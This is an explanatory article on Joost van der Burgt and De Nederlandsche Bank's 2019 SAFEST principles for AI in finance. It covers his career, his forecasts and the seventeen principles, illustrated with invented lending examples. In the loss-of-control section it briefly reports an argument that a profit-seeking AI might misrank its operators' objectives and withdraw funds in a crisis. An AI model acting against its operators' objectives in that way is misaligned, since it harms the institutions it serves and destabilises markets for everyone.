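# Joost van der Burgt and De Nederlandsche Bank's principles for AI in finance

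## Who is Joost van der Burgt, and how did he come to write DNB's AI principles?

Joost van der Burgt is a policy advisor who worked on artificial intelligence at De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank. He is publicly known for one document, *General principles for the use of Artificial Intelligence in the financial sector* (2019), in which DNB proposed how banks, insurers and other financial firms could use AI responsibly. He is its only named author. Its 17 principles are grouped under six headings, abbreviated as SAFEST: soundness, accountability, fairness, ethics, skills and transparency. According to *Dutch supervisors on AI at insurance companies* (Altemuhl, 2019), a note for the consultancy Milliman, DNB's paper was one of two articles on AI that the Dutch financial supervisors published on 25 July 2019.

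### Two supervisors and a discussion paper

In the Netherlands, two authorities divide financial supervision by task, so a bank deals with both. DNB handles prudential supervision, which means checking that banks, insurers and pension funds stay solvent and are soundly managed. The Dutch Authority for the Financial Markets (AFM) handles conduct supervision, which covers how firms treat their customers and behave in markets.

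DNB's later study *Perspectives on Explainable AI in The Financial Sector* (2021) shows roughly how the AFM and DNB divide supervision when a bank uses AI. The researchers asked the AFM about models that help decide on consumer loans, because the AFM checks whether lenders keep to the Dutch lending standards, which limit how much a customer may borrow. They asked DNB about a model that estimates how likely mortgage customers are to default, which the bank uses to work out how much capital it must hold. They also asked DNB about software that looks for suspicious transactions, since DNB enforces the law against money laundering at banks. In *2024 an AI odyssey* (2024), DNB still described its work on AI as part of its prudential and anti-money-laundering mandate.

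AI can fall on both sides of this line, since a faulty credit model can both lose a bank money and turn down the wrong applicants. Van der Burgt wrote from DNB's side and called soundness the aspect "of our primary concern" from a prudential perspective. He conceded that fairness was mainly a matter of conduct risk, which is the AFM's field, but he included it anyway, arguing that society's trust in finance depends on AI not accidentally disadvantaging groups of customers.

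DNB published the principles as a discussion paper, which an authority uses to try out ideas before deciding whether to act on them, and which creates no legal duties. The paper gave DNB's "preliminary view on a set of possible principles" and invited comments until 18 October 2019, about twelve weeks after publication. DNB asked whether AI called for a regulatory response and, if so, what its scope and form should be. It also asked what firms could already do to make sure they complied with existing rules. DNB promised to publish the comments, except where a sender asked for confidentiality, and to report on the outcome during 2020.

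The principles imposed no new rules on banks in August 2019. The Financial Supervision Act still applied, and van der Burgt reprinted its relevant articles in an appendix.

### Studies and posts

Most of what is public about his career comes from two short biographies, one on AI Summit London's *Joost van der Burgt* speaker page and one published with his journal article *Explainable AI in banking* (2020). They agree almost word for word. Speakers and authors usually supply their own biographies, so both are probably the same account rather than independent confirmation. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since the degrees and employers it lists are ordinary facts that can be checked.

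According to that account, he earned a bachelor's degree in business studies at Fontys in Eindhoven and another in philosophy at Tilburg University. He also earned two master's degrees, one in political philosophy at the University of Amsterdam and one in risk management at the business school of VU University Amsterdam. Neither biography includes the years of these degrees.

Before joining DNB, he spent four years, from about 2011, in the strategy and risk analysis department of the AFM, the conduct supervisor. Part of his work concerned fintech (new financial services built on digital technology) and what technological innovation would mean for the financial sector. He moved to DNB, the prudential supervisor, in August 2015. Experience at both supervisors is useful for writing about AI, which concerns them both.

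Neither biography describes his first years at DNB. By October 2019 he was a senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence, and in 2020 his title also included fintech. The bibliographic record of *Explainable AI in banking* (2020) lists him in the Policy Office of DNB's Supervision Policy Division. The name suggests that this unit works on the rules and expectations for supervision rather than examining individual banks.

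He was also studying AI while advising on it. According to both biographies, he was "currently pursuing" a further bachelor's degree, in artificial intelligence, at VU. Whether he finished it is unknown.

According to AI Summit London, he also represented DNB in two international groups. The first was the financial technology task force of the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree minimum standards for banks, especially on how much capital they must hold. Those standards have no legal force until national or European lawmakers adopt them. The second was a working group on AI under the Joint Committee, where the European Union's three supervisory authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) coordinate on subjects that span their fields.

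Groups like this consist mostly of specialists from the member authorities. They compare what each authority sees at home and prepare reports or positions for the parent committee, which decides what to do with them. His membership means DNB trusted van der Burgt to represent it on the subject among foreign colleagues. The profile lists neither the dates of his membership nor any document he worked on, so we can't tell from it how much he shaped the results.

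### How the paper came about

There is no public record of who at DNB asked for a paper on AI or why van der Burgt was the one to write it. The introduction suggests a possible motive for DNB, which is that more and more supervisors and international organisations were publishing their views on AI and its consequences for supervision. Van der Burgt drew freely on their work. He took his definition of AI from a 2017 report by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. His overview of what firms already did with AI drew in part on 2018 publications by the French, German, Luxembourg and Singaporean supervisors.

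DNB was also getting to know the subject itself. Van der Burgt called the paper "a first supervisory step into this phenomenon". The principles start only on page 33 and end before page 41. The earlier chapters explain what AI is, where it came from and how Dutch financial firms were using it, including a chatbot on one insurer's website. A reader who knew nothing about machine learning could follow the paper from the beginning.

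DNB wanted a paper on AI and Van der Burgt was a senior advisor for AI there, which is enough to explain why he wrote it. His degrees in risk management and philosophy also suited the task, since the paper covers both the reliability of models and the ethics of their use, but that connection is an interpretation made in hindsight.

### Did he lead DNB's work on AI?

Writing the principles doesn't by itself show that Van der Burgt led DNB's work on AI, though some of the evidence does point that way. He was the sole named author of the 2019 paper that set out DNB's first position, held a senior post with AI in the title, and spoke for DNB on technology in the two international groups. DNB also presented its 2021 study of explainable AI, about whether people can be shown how a model reaches its outcomes, as a further exploration of one of the paper's central principles.

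None of this indicates that he held a management post. "Senior policy advisor" is a specialist's title, and neither biography mentions him running a team, department or programme. The 2019 paper uses "we" throughout to mean DNB and presents its proposals as DNB's preliminary view.

Van der Burgt is not among the people named as being in charge. The explainability study came out of iForum, a DNB programme for joint pilots with the financial sector on technology and supervision. After its first year, iForum had 21 initiatives and 27 participating organisations. *Show & Tell* (2020), DNB's slides for an online presentation of the programme in December 2020, lists Lars van de Ven as iForum's team lead and Patrick de Neef as DNB's chief innovation officer. DNB published the study without naming individual authors.

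Van der Burgt is a named author of the academic version, *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021), by Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues. He is the third of its four authors and the only one from DNB. The other three worked at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht. Two HU researchers carried out all 13 interviews, with 21 employees of three banks and two supervisory authorities. The supervisors wanted all ten types of information on the researchers' list, from the data behind a particular outcome to the names of the people accountable for a system. The banks generally thought only some of these were relevant to a supervisor.

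The academic paper keeps the five organisations anonymous, but DNB's own publication identifies the two supervisors as DNB and the AFM. Van der Burgt therefore co-authored a study that examined his own employer, among others, which is a reason to value the HU researchers' role in the interviews. His dual role also makes it hard to say what he contributed. He may have supplied access, supervisory knowledge, text or all of these.

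"Led" is defensible if it means that he was the lead author of the principles and, around 2019 and 2020, DNB's most visible specialist on the subject. He may also have led in a looser sense, since a senior advisor in a policy department often does most of the work on a topic without managing anybody. None of these sources supports the claim that he directed DNB's AI policy or the people working on it.

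### Talks and other public traces

Two of van der Burgt's public appearances are traceable, but only one has a firm date. It was an event on AI and the future of risk management, held at the Amsterdam offices of the bank ING on 30 October 2019, twelve days after the comment period on his paper closed. Qwoted, a network that connects reporters with experts, lists three speakers: van der Burgt, Jos Gheerardyn of the company Yields.io, and Vaidotas Kurlianskas, a data science manager at ING. The listing doesn't give the titles of their talks.

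The other was AI Summit London, a commercial conference. The programme listed him for the chairperson's welcome at 10:00 and for a session at 11:10 called "Future challenges for AI in Finance: A Regulatory Perspective", so he seems to have chaired at least part of a day as well as speaking. No recording or transcript of the session has turned up, and its title alone doesn't show what views he expressed.

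The year of that conference can't be determined from the page, but it was probably before 2024. The page carries a banner for the edition of 12 and 13 June 2024, though organisers often update banners across a whole site without changing old speaker pages. The profile is nearly identical to van der Burgt's 2020 biography. If it dated from 2024, he would have held much the same post and still been working on the same bachelor's degree four years later.

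The Dutch government's advisory council on long-term policy included him in a long list of people from ministries, inspectorates, companies and universities in its report on AI. The entry gives his affiliation, De Nederlandsche Bank, but not what he contributed. Van den Berg and Kuiper also thanked him in their 2020 white paper on explainable AI in finance, which supplied the framework for the iForum study. This suggests that he was in contact with the Utrecht group before their joint paper appeared.

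### The last known post

The latest dated work connecting van der Burgt with DNB is his paper with Kuiper and other Utrecht researchers, published in November 2021. The team last consulted one of its sources on 10 September that year. HU's catalogue entry for the paper lists him as affiliated with DNB "at the time of writing". People usually add that phrase when an author has since moved on, so he had probably left DNB before the entry was written. The entry doesn't include his next position.

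Other names appear beside DNB's AI work from about then. In *Meer ruimte voor innovatie*, Engbers (2022) presented iForum's AI plans for 2022, which included working out the three most important SAFEST principles with the sector. By July 2024 Frans van Bruggen was senior policy advisor on fintech and AI, the fields van der Burgt had covered. He had been at DNB for three years, according to the programme for a DNB symposium that month, *De impact van AI op de financiële sector en het toezicht*, so he arrived in about 2021. He was still in a similar post in March 2025, when Informa Connect's *Frans Van Bruggen* page announced him as a speaker in London.

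The timing fits a handover in the second half of 2021, but the two men may equally have overlapped, and no source calls van Bruggen his successor. Van der Burgt's current position is unknown. The last one that can be dated with confidence is senior policy advisor on artificial intelligence and fintech at DNB, in 2020, and he was still affiliated with DNB in 2021.

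## What did he expect AI to do to finance, and which risks did he see?

Van der Burgt expected AI to spread through finance until customers hardly noticed it. In 2019 Dutch firms were already using it for fairly ordinary work. Rabobank matched a new customer's selfie with the photo on an identity document, and ING had a tool that helped bond traders decide what price to quote. He drew on a 2018 World Economic Forum report for examples of what might come next. These included improvements on existing work, such as predicting loan defaults more accurately, and new products, such as loans offered at the moment a customer needs the money. He also foresaw "self-driving finance", in which AI would first help people manage their money and eventually manage it for them.

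He thought it was hard, if not impossible, to predict whether these global trends would reach the Netherlands, because much depended on regulation. New European payment rules would probably encourage AI services in lending and payments, while privacy law limited what firms could do with personal data. He made a bolder forecast about computers and gave dates for it.

### The forecast from computing power

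Van der Burgt saw growing computing power as the main driver of AI. The fastest supercomputer when he wrote was Summit, in the United States, which could do 200 million billion calculations with decimal numbers a second (200 petaflops). He estimated that the graphics cards in home computers trailed the fastest supercomputers by about 12 years, and that phones trailed home computers by about nine. If the trend continued, home computers would match Summit by 2030 and phones would match it by 2039.

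The desk forecast is going to fail by a wide margin. The best home card is still the RTX 5090 from early 2025, which Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090* page describes as the most powerful consumer graphics card ever made. How far it falls short of Summit depends on numerical precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number. Summit's 200 petaflops refers to 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need. Games mostly use 32-bit numbers, and AI models can often run on much less precise ones. The speeds below come from NVIDIA's specifications for the card.

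| Precision | RTX 5090 peak speed (teraflops) | Summit's 200 petaflops is faster by a factor of | Doublings still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 1.6 | 122,000 | 16.9 |
| 32-bit | 104.8 | 1,900 | 10.9 |
| 4-bit | 1,676 | 119 | 6.9 |

He assumed that performance doubles every 18 months, which allows about two doublings between December 2026 and the start of 2030. The card needs almost eleven at 32 bits, and about seven even at 4 bits, the precision most favourable to his forecast. The 4-bit figure also overstates how close the card is to Summit, because Summit's own chips ran much faster at low precision too.

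Home users may get only one new generation of cards before 2030. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape* says leakers disagree on whether the next cards will arrive in late 2027 or in 2028. Price is another obstacle. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reported that the cheapest American listings for the RTX 5090 had passed $5,000 by September 2026, more than double the launch price.

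Slower progress is part of the explanation. Between NVIDIA's top card of 2020 and the RTX 5090, 32-bit speed rose from 35.6 to 104.8 teraflops, doubling about every 33 months. But the 12-year lag was doubtful from the start. At 18 months per doubling, 12 years gives eight doublings, or a factor of 256, so the best home card of 2018 should have reached about 780 teraflops, which is more than the RTX 5090 reaches at 32 bits. Japan's Earth Simulator, the fastest supercomputer of 2002, had a peak of 40 teraflops, and NVIDIA's top home card passed that figure only in 2022. That is a lag of 20 years, even when the card's 32-bit speed is compared with the supercomputer's 64-bit speed.

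Van der Burgt had considered the objection that chips would stop improving so fast. Intel had admitted in 2015 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now took 30 months instead of 24. He replied that performance depends on more than transistors, that engineers were working on alternatives such as stacked chips and carbon nanotubes, and that even slower growth would still be exponential. But slower growth would still delay the dates in his forecast, because eleven doublings take about 16 years at the pace he assumed and 30 years at the pace of recent cards.

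His vaguer prediction that existing AI capabilities would fit into ever smaller systems has held up much better. Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Consumer graphics cards improved too slowly to explain this alone, so much of the gain probably came from models that need less computing for the same result, whereas he had expected most of it to come from better hardware.

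### Could AI outperform bankers and traders?

Van der Burgt expected machines to match the human brain in raw computing power "in the coming years" and then quickly surpass it. The researchers he cited put the brain's equivalent between one exaflop (a thousand petaflops) and one zettaflop, a thousand times more. The fastest supercomputer of November 2026, LineShine in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflops, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). That is above the low estimate, but the high estimate is about 455 times greater. The forecast is therefore half right at best, and such a wide range makes it hard to refute.

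He cautioned that brains don't perform floating-point operations, that neuroscientists are far from understanding how brains work, and that matching a brain's computing power would not by itself create a sentient machine with human-like general intelligence.

Still, he used the comparison with the brain again in his argument about finance, which rests mainly on games. AI had beaten the best humans at chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. In 2017, the program Libratus had also beaten top professionals at poker, where players hide their cards. Van der Burgt compared the stock market to chess and Go, because all participants have access to the same information. He compared banking and insurance to poker, because customers know things about their finances and risks that the firm doesn't. He concluded that, with computing power approaching that of the brain, AI could surpass people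 in trading, banking and insurance, "perhaps sooner than we think".

The comparison between the stock market and chess is mistaken. In game theory, perfect information means that each player knows every earlier move when choosing the next one. Traders can't see each other's holdings or plans, so trading is more like poker, even if everyone reads the same company reports. Van der Burgt equated perfect information with the efficient-market hypothesis, which holds instead that prices already reflect the available information, so nobody can reliably beat the market by using it. That hypothesis also counts against his conclusion, because if prices already reflected everything worth knowing, a cleverer trader, human or machine, would have little left to gain.

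This error weakens his argument less than it might seem to, since AI had also won at poker. A more serious problem is that games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play against itself any number of times, which is how AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) point out in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that finance often lacks these conditions. The rules are usually unclear, participants often don't know each other's objectives, and some can change the rules to their own advantage. A typical developed country also has a systemic financial crisis in only one year out of 43, and each crisis differs in its details, so a machine has little to learn from.

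In the same paper, Danielsson and Uthemann give reasons to take his conclusion seriously for everyday work. They think AI generally helps with day-to-day supervision, including risk management and fraud, because data is plentiful, rules are mostly fixed and mistakes do little damage. Much routine lending and claims handling meets similar conditions.

Unlike poker players, insurers can also collect some of the information they are missing. One of van der Burgt's own examples is Fairzekering, a Dutch car insurance product that records how customers drive and offers discounts of up to 35%. The insurer gains by collecting more information and doesn't need a machine that makes good decisions without it. Van der Burgt did add that trading algorithms, which already placed about 70% of orders in some markets, beat people mainly by being faster rather than by making better decisions.

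### Wolves, huskies and job applicants

The paper also includes a page of AI failures. In one, researchers at the University of Washington trained a program to tell wolves from huskies. Every wolf in the training photographs stood in snow and no husky did, so the program learned to detect snow. Van der Burgt presented this as an accident caused by poor training data, but the researchers had chosen the pictures that way on purpose, to test whether people would notice a bad model once they saw an explanation of its decisions. The example still illustrates his point, because a credit model could make the same kind of mistake by learning a feature of the years its data covers instead of a feature of good borrowers. It would then look accurate until conditions changed.

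Another case was recruiting software that Amazon scrapped because it was biased against women, as Reuters reported in 2018. Amazon had tried to exclude gender from the data, but the software still used other details as proxies for it. A lender that deletes a sensitive column from its records could have the same problem.

Van der Burgt conceded that people make mistakes too, but he worried that an AI "fails diligently, at scale, and often in unexpected ways". A faulty model can treat every loan applicant wrongly until somebody notices, which affects more people than one loan officer with a bad habit would.

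### Why finance is special

Van der Burgt thought these failures would matter more in finance than in many other industries, because the financial system depends on trust and the public holds it to a higher standard. Many customers regard a bank or pension fund as something like a utility, so they see their data as a by-product of the service, not something for the firm to sell. A firm can therefore damage its reputation even when it uses data legally.

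He also pointed out that problems spread quickly from one institution to the next in the global financial crisis, and he feared that small incidents could have major consequences once AI managed more transactions. He wanted international minimum standards because the financial system crosses borders, and firms could otherwise move their AI activities to the country with the weakest rules.

His remaining reasons concern data. Laws and habits differ between countries, so data on mortgages, pensions and credit often represents only the domestic market, and the Dutch market is small. Financial rules also change continually, which makes older records a poor guide to the present. Both points weaken his argument from games, although he didn't connect them, because a Dutch bank can't generate millions of real mortgages under fixed rules the way a Go program can generate games.

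Healthcare and energy share some of these features, especially the need for public trust. Finance differs mostly in how quickly one firm's losses can spread to others, which is his strongest reason for a specific response from supervisors.

### Technology firms as a systemic risk

Van der Burgt suggested, in a single sentence, that the concept of systemic importance might one day have to include large technology companies, because financial firms increasingly relied on them for AI services and infrastructure. Supervisors consider institutions, mostly banks, systemically important if their failure could endanger the whole financial system, and set stricter requirements for them.

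By 2024 this was a regular concern at DNB. In his September speech *Painting like Rembrandt*, executive board member Steven Maijoor asked what would happen if large technology companies were "no longer able or willing to fulfil their obligations" (Maijoor, 2024). He added that many of them are outside Europe and that geopolitical tensions were rising, a worry absent from the 2019 paper. But he also thought supervisors already had frameworks for assessing concentration and dependence on outside suppliers.

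In its supervisory strategy for 2025 to 2028, DNB raised concerns about the growing market power of a few very large providers such as Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Google, the Dutch technology magazine Computable reported in November 2024. DNB saw too much concentration in both AI applications and cloud services, so a fault in one provider's model could appear at many institutions at once.

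European lawmakers have since adopted something close to van der Burgt's suggestion. Technology providers that are critical to the financial sector now fall under a European oversight regime meant to address the risk of depending on a few suppliers, though the regime doesn't impose bank-like capital requirements on them. Van der Burgt saw the problem early, but there is no evidence that his sentence influenced the regime or DNB's later strategy. Other supervisors could easily have reached the same idea from the same facts.

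### Controls before buffers

He also suggested to supervisors that, for AI, "strong operational controls could be more important than capital and liquidity buffers". Capital absorbs a bank's losses, and liquid assets let it pay customers who withdraw their money. Operational controls include testing a model before use, monitoring its results and having a fallback when it breaks down.

Van der Burgt didn't spell out his reasoning, but it was probably that capital helps a bank survive a loss that has already happened. It doesn't stop a model from rejecting the wrong applicants or restart a payment system. He also expected more firms to earn money from data instead of from interest and fees, and for such firms a measure designed around loan losses would be less informative.

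The proposal fits some AI failures better than others. If a model underestimates the risk of mortgages for years, the bank suffers ordinary loan losses and needs capital to absorb them. Controls also fail sometimes, which is a reason to keep both capital and controls. He wrote only that controls "could" matter more, and he offered no figures.

### Is loss of control among his concerns?

Van der Burgt was concerned with failures of firms and markets: unreliable models, unfair treatment of customers, damaged trust and shocks that spread. He did not analyse the risk of losing human control over AI in the 2019 paper. The closest he came was mentioning HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in the history chapter as an example of AI in popular culture. The principles include the phrase "human-in-the-loop", but it means that people review a system's results for errors and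 bias.

In the abstract of his 2020 article, van der Burgt was concerned with explainability and trust. He described the "black box" problem, in which people can't see how a model reaches its results. This could make a system harder to control, but he treated the problem as a question of how much explanation banks and supervisors need in different situations.

Danielsson and Uthemann list misalignment, the difficulty of making an AI follow its operators' objectives, among the ways AI could destabilise the financial system. They say an AI with a broad goal such as profit may rank its objectives badly in situations its training data didn't cover. In a crisis, it might withdraw money from the market to protect its own institution, and if many AIs did so at once, they would deepen the crisis.

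## What do the SAFEST principles ask of a bank or insurer?

Dutch banks and insurers already had a legal duty to keep their operations sound and under control, and the principles spell out what that duty could mean when they use AI. Van der Burgt referred to three articles of the Financial Supervision Act. Article 3:10 requires a policy against conflicts of interest, offences and other conduct that could damage confidence in the firm or the markets. Article 3:17 requires a firm to control its business processes and risks. Article 3:18 makes a firm that outsources work responsible for ensuring that the company doing the work follows the same rules.

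None of these articles mentions AI, but they apply to it. A bank that lets a faulty model set its loan prices is failing to control a business risk, whatever technology it uses. Van der Burgt also thought that existing law might have gaps and that society might expect more than the law requires, so some of the principles go further than the law. Where stricter rules govern an activity, those rules take precedence.

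### Which applications face the full demands

A chatbot needs fewer safeguards than a system that decides on mortgages. Van der Burgt showed this in a chart with two axes. The first is materiality, meaning how much an application matters to the firm's continuity or to its customers. The second is the purpose of the AI, in five steps. For example, a descriptive system counts late loan payments, a diagnostic one looks for their causes, a predictive one estimates who will pay late next, a prescriptive one recommends a response, and an automated one carries it out. The principles apply in full to automated systems of high materiality and only to a limited extent to descriptive systems of low materiality.

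The chart has no numbers or boundaries, so each firm has to place its own applications on it and has an obvious reason to place them low. The materiality axis also combines the effect on customers with the effect on the firm. A loan model at a large bank could matter a great deal to a few thousand applicants but hardly affect the bank's survival. Prenio and Yong (2021), in *Humans keeping AI in check*, a study for the Bank for International Settlements, suggested separating the two. Conduct supervisors would look hardest at AI with a high impact on customers, and prudential supervisors at internal models that need their approval, such as those for calculating capital.

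### Soundness (principles 1 to 5)

Soundness comes first because DNB is a prudential supervisor, and an unreliable model can threaten a firm's solvency as well as its operations. Van der Burgt was also concerned that many firms might use the same or similar AI. An error that one firm could survive might then hit all of them at once.

Principle 1 is about complying with the rules, including non-financial ones such as privacy law. Where possible, developers should build the rules into the system. The firm also needs fall-back plans for its core processes so that, for example, an insurer can still pay claims when its claims software breaks down.

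Under Principle 2, which covers financial risks, subject experts work with the developers. For a model that predicts loan defaults, these are experts in credit risk and in handling troubled loans. The firm can set a floor or ceiling for the model's outputs, or send unusual results to an expert for a decision. It documents how it measures performance and retrains the model when the data, the economy or the law changes significantly. It also decides in advance what counts as failure, using stricter criteria as materiality rises.

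Under principle 3, firms should pay special attention to model risk in material applications. They should choose models partly for their simplicity, reliability and explainability, and keep similar models consistent. For example, a bank shouldn't assume high losses for a group of borrowers when it estimates losses and low losses for the same group when it sets prices. Firms should also regularly compare the AI's results with those of a conventional model. The comparison can't show which model is right, but staff can use disagreements to decide which cases to examine. If the results hardly differ, the firm may not need the more complicated model.

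Material systems also need people "in the loop" or "on the loop". Prenio and Yong explain that people in the loop intervene in the AI's decisions, while people on the loop intervene during design and in later reviews. They warn that reviewers may accept a model's results to avoid having to justify a different view. A person placed at the end of the process may therefore achieve little without the time and authority to disagree.

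Under Principle 4, a firm's data should be correct, complete and representative. Van der Burgt singled out selection bias, which is hard for lenders to avoid because they find out whether the applicants they accepted repaid their loans, but never whether the ones they rejected would have. The firm should also archive its original training data so that someone can later trace the source of an error.

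Under principle 5, a firm applies the same policy to AI it buys or outsources as to its own systems, in line with article 3:18. This can be difficult because suppliers may use their intellectual property rights to limit how much of the model a bank can see.

### Accountability (principles 6 to 8)

Under principle 6, one or more board members are ultimately accountable for the firm's AI, including systems from outside suppliers. Van der Burgt did not accept model complexity or reliance on a third party as an excuse. Principle 7 makes AI part of the firm's ordinary risk management, with clear roles at every level and systems that auditors can check.

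Responsibility is harder to assign at the lower levels. Prenio and Yong ask whether the developer, the head of the credit department or the chief executive should be responsible if an algorithm systematically turns down black applicants from one postcode. Van der Burgt answered that the firm should settle this explicitly, but he let the firm decide how to divide the responsibility.

Under Principle 8, an expert should review a particular decision when a customer or auditor asks and a review is appropriate. The expert should explain the decision, correct it if necessary, and consider relevant new information from the customer once the firm has verified it.

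### Fairness (principles 9 and 10)

Under principle 9, a firm defines what it means by fairness and then measures whether its AI meets that definition. Van der Burgt distinguished process fairness from outcome fairness. Process fairness concerns what goes into the model, especially personal attributes, and is meant to prevent the firm from treating people differently because of who they are. Outcome fairness concerns the results, and is meant to prevent a model from harming one group more than others even when it applies the same rules to everyone.

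The two can conflict, as in this invented example. A lender receives applications from 1,000 creditworthy people in group A, 1,000 in group B, and others who would default. Its model doesn't use group membership, but it wrongly rejects 50 of the creditworthy applicants in group A (5%) and 120 in group B (12%).

The lender meets the most obvious requirement of process fairness, since group membership isn't among the inputs. The process may still be unfair if another input, such as postcode, acts as a proxy for group membership, as other inputs did in Amazon's recruiting software. The lender does badly on outcome fairness, since a creditworthy applicant from group B is 2.4 times as likely to be turned down.

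Suppose the lender accepts everyone whose risk score is below a cut-off, and that the present cut-off produces the fewest wrong decisions overall. It could change the cut-off in several ways, with these invented results:

| Cut-off | Creditworthy applicants rejected, A | Creditworthy applicants rejected, B | Change in defaulters accepted | Change in wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for both groups (now) | 50 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
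| Looser for B only | 50 | 50 | +90 | +20 |
| Looser for both | 20 | 50 | +140 | +40 |
| Stricter for A only | 120 | 120 | −60 | +10 |

Every change reduces accuracy. A looser cut-off for group B equalises the rejection rates, but two people with the same score may then get different answers because of their group, which sacrifices process fairness. Equal treatment law might also forbid it, depending on the group. A looser cut-off for everyone avoids that problem but leaves a gap of three percentage points. Turning down 70 more good applicants in group A equalises the rates with the smallest loss of accuracy, but helps nobody in group B. Better data on group B might reduce the gap without these sacrifices.

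Van der Burgt didn't say which option a lender should choose or how large a gap is acceptable. The lender has to justify its choice, document it and keep the reasoning available for review. Prenio and Yong note that there are more than 20 mathematical definitions of fairness, that some firms may find it hard to choose one, and that customers may expect more than the chosen definition requires. A firm could also pick whichever definition its model already meets. Documentation doesn't prevent that, but it lets a supervisor challenge the firm's reasoning.

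HSBC found a similar problem in a study based on Singapore's principles for AI in finance. Its system would reject more loan applications from foreign nationals if it ignored nationality, according to CNPLaw's *Fairness Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (2021). HSBC's finding covers all rejections, while the invented example counts only wrong ones, but in both cases leaving out a personal attribute does not make the results equal.

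Principle 10 adds human reviews for unintentional bias, including after a decision if a customer asks. The invented lender would first have to discover its gap, which is harder than the example suggests. If it doesn't record group membership, it can't compare the groups, and privacy law may limit what it can record. It also doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it could only estimate the 5% and 12%.

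Once the lender knew about the gap, it would also have to act under the earlier principles. Its credit experts would check whether the training data represented group B properly and whether a conventional model had the same problem. They could also send borderline cases to a loan officer. The responsible board member would have to answer for the gap even if a supplier had built the model. A rejected applicant could ask for a review and supply proof of income that the model had lacked.

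### Ethics and skills (principles 11 to 15)

Van der Burgt wanted firms to meet ethical standards that go beyond the law. Under principle 11, a firm writes a code with criteria for which tasks are suitable for AI and which models, methods and data it will use. The invented lender might let its model approve loans but leave every rejection to a person. Staff with ethical concerns can take them to an ethics commission or a similar body. Prenio and Yong single out the DNB paper for raising the question of whether a firm should use AI for a task at all.

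Principle 12 requires AI to respect the firm's values as well as its legal obligations. In particular, AI shouldn't exploit customers' habits or psychological biases in ways that harm their finances. A lender that can time a loan offer for when a customer needs money can also time it for when the customer is most likely to overspend, and doing so may be legal and profitable.

The weakness of these two principles is that each firm largely sets its own standard, so a firm with modest values can meet it easily. The law does provide a minimum, and Article 3:10 also covers lawful acts so contrary to accepted standards that they seriously damage confidence in the firm.

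The skills principles are meant to ensure that people in the firm can carry out the other principles. Board members need enough current knowledge to understand the risks of AI in the firm's core processes (principle 13). Risk managers and compliance staff, who check the departments that run the business, need training to assess and audit AI (principle 14). Everyone who works with an AI system should know its strengths and limitations (principle 15). At the invented lender, a compliance officer would need to know how to look for proxies such as postcode. Van der Burgt specified no qualifications or hours of training, so a supervisor would have to judge case by case whether a board knows enough.

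### Transparency and explanation (principles 16 and 17)

The paper's transparency requirements apply mostly inside the firm. Under principle 16, the firm tells its own staff about its AI policy and documents why it chose a model, what the model's limitations are and when to stop using it. The firm may choose a more accurate model over a more explainable one, but it has to give reasons and get approval at the appropriate level.

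Principle 17 is about tracing and explaining results. Van der Burgt distinguished between global and local explanations of these results. A global explanation shows how the inputs contribute to the model's results overall. At the invented lender, it might show that income and existing debt matter most, followed by postcode. A local explanation shows how an individual result would change if the inputs were different. It might show that the model would have accepted a particular applicant if their monthly debt payments had been €200 lower.

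The global explanation would help the board or a supervisor notice that postcode might be causing the gap between the groups, and the local one would help a rejected applicant or the expert who reviews the case. Neither shows that the model is right, since an accurate account of how a model uses postcode doesn't justify using it. Van der Burgt asked for these explanations only "where feasible". For models too complex to explain this way, such as advanced neural networks, he wanted experts to examine the results periodically.

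Van der Burgt returned to the subject in *Explainable AI in banking*, a seven-page article published in the *Journal of Digital Banking* in 2020. Only subscribers can read the full text. In the public abstract, he attributes the "black box" problem to techniques such as deep learning, which can also be extremely accurate. He says people readily agree that explainability matters, but find it harder to agree on what it means, and harder still to agree on how much performance to give up for it. He thinks the right level and kind of explanation depend on the situation, but the abstract gives no rule for choosing them.

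His 2019 paper contains part of a method for weighing accuracy against explainability, although he didn't present it that way. The comparison with a conventional model under principle 3 shows how much accuracy a firm would lose by using a simpler model. If the invented lender's complex model is barely better than an ordinary credit score, the lender would lose almost no accuracy by switching to the score and has little excuse for the black box. The choice is harder when the complex model is much better, for example at spotting fraud.

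Other supervisors have been more definite. According to Prenio and Yong, the European insurance and pensions authority wanted insurers to aim for explainable algorithms in high-impact uses, even if performance suffered. It allowed alternatives, such as closer human oversight, if no explainable model would work. Van der Burgt's approach is more flexible, but it makes it harder for a bank to know in advance whether its explanation will be good enough.

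### What came from Singapore

Van der Burgt wrote that the FEAT principles of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) had partly inspired his six headings. MAS published the 14 principles in November 2018 to promote fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in firms' use of AI and data analytics. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy*, a report for an international programme on financial inclusion, reprints them all.

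| Heading | FEAT principles | SAFEST principles | Main change in SAFEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | none | 5 | New heading; FEAT dealt with accuracy under fairness |
| Accountability | 5 | 3 | A board member has final accountability |
| Fairness | 4 | 2 | The firm defines fairness and measures it |
| Ethics | 2 | 2 | The firm decides which tasks are unsuitable for AI |
| Skills | none | 3 | New heading; FEAT asked firms to raise management and board awareness |
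| Transparency | 3 | 2 | The focus moves from customers to the firm |

Van der Burgt kept more of MAS's principles than the four headings. In both documents, firms are accountable for bought-in models, align AI with their own ethical standards and do more for material applications. His sentence about considering a customer's additional information during a review is almost identical to MAS's. The fairness principles differ more. MAS allowed AI to disadvantage a group systematically if the firm could justify it. PwC's *Building Trust in AI and Data Analytics* (2018) pointed out that MAS didn't define "justified". Van der Burgt also left the definition to firms, but wanted them to make it measurable.

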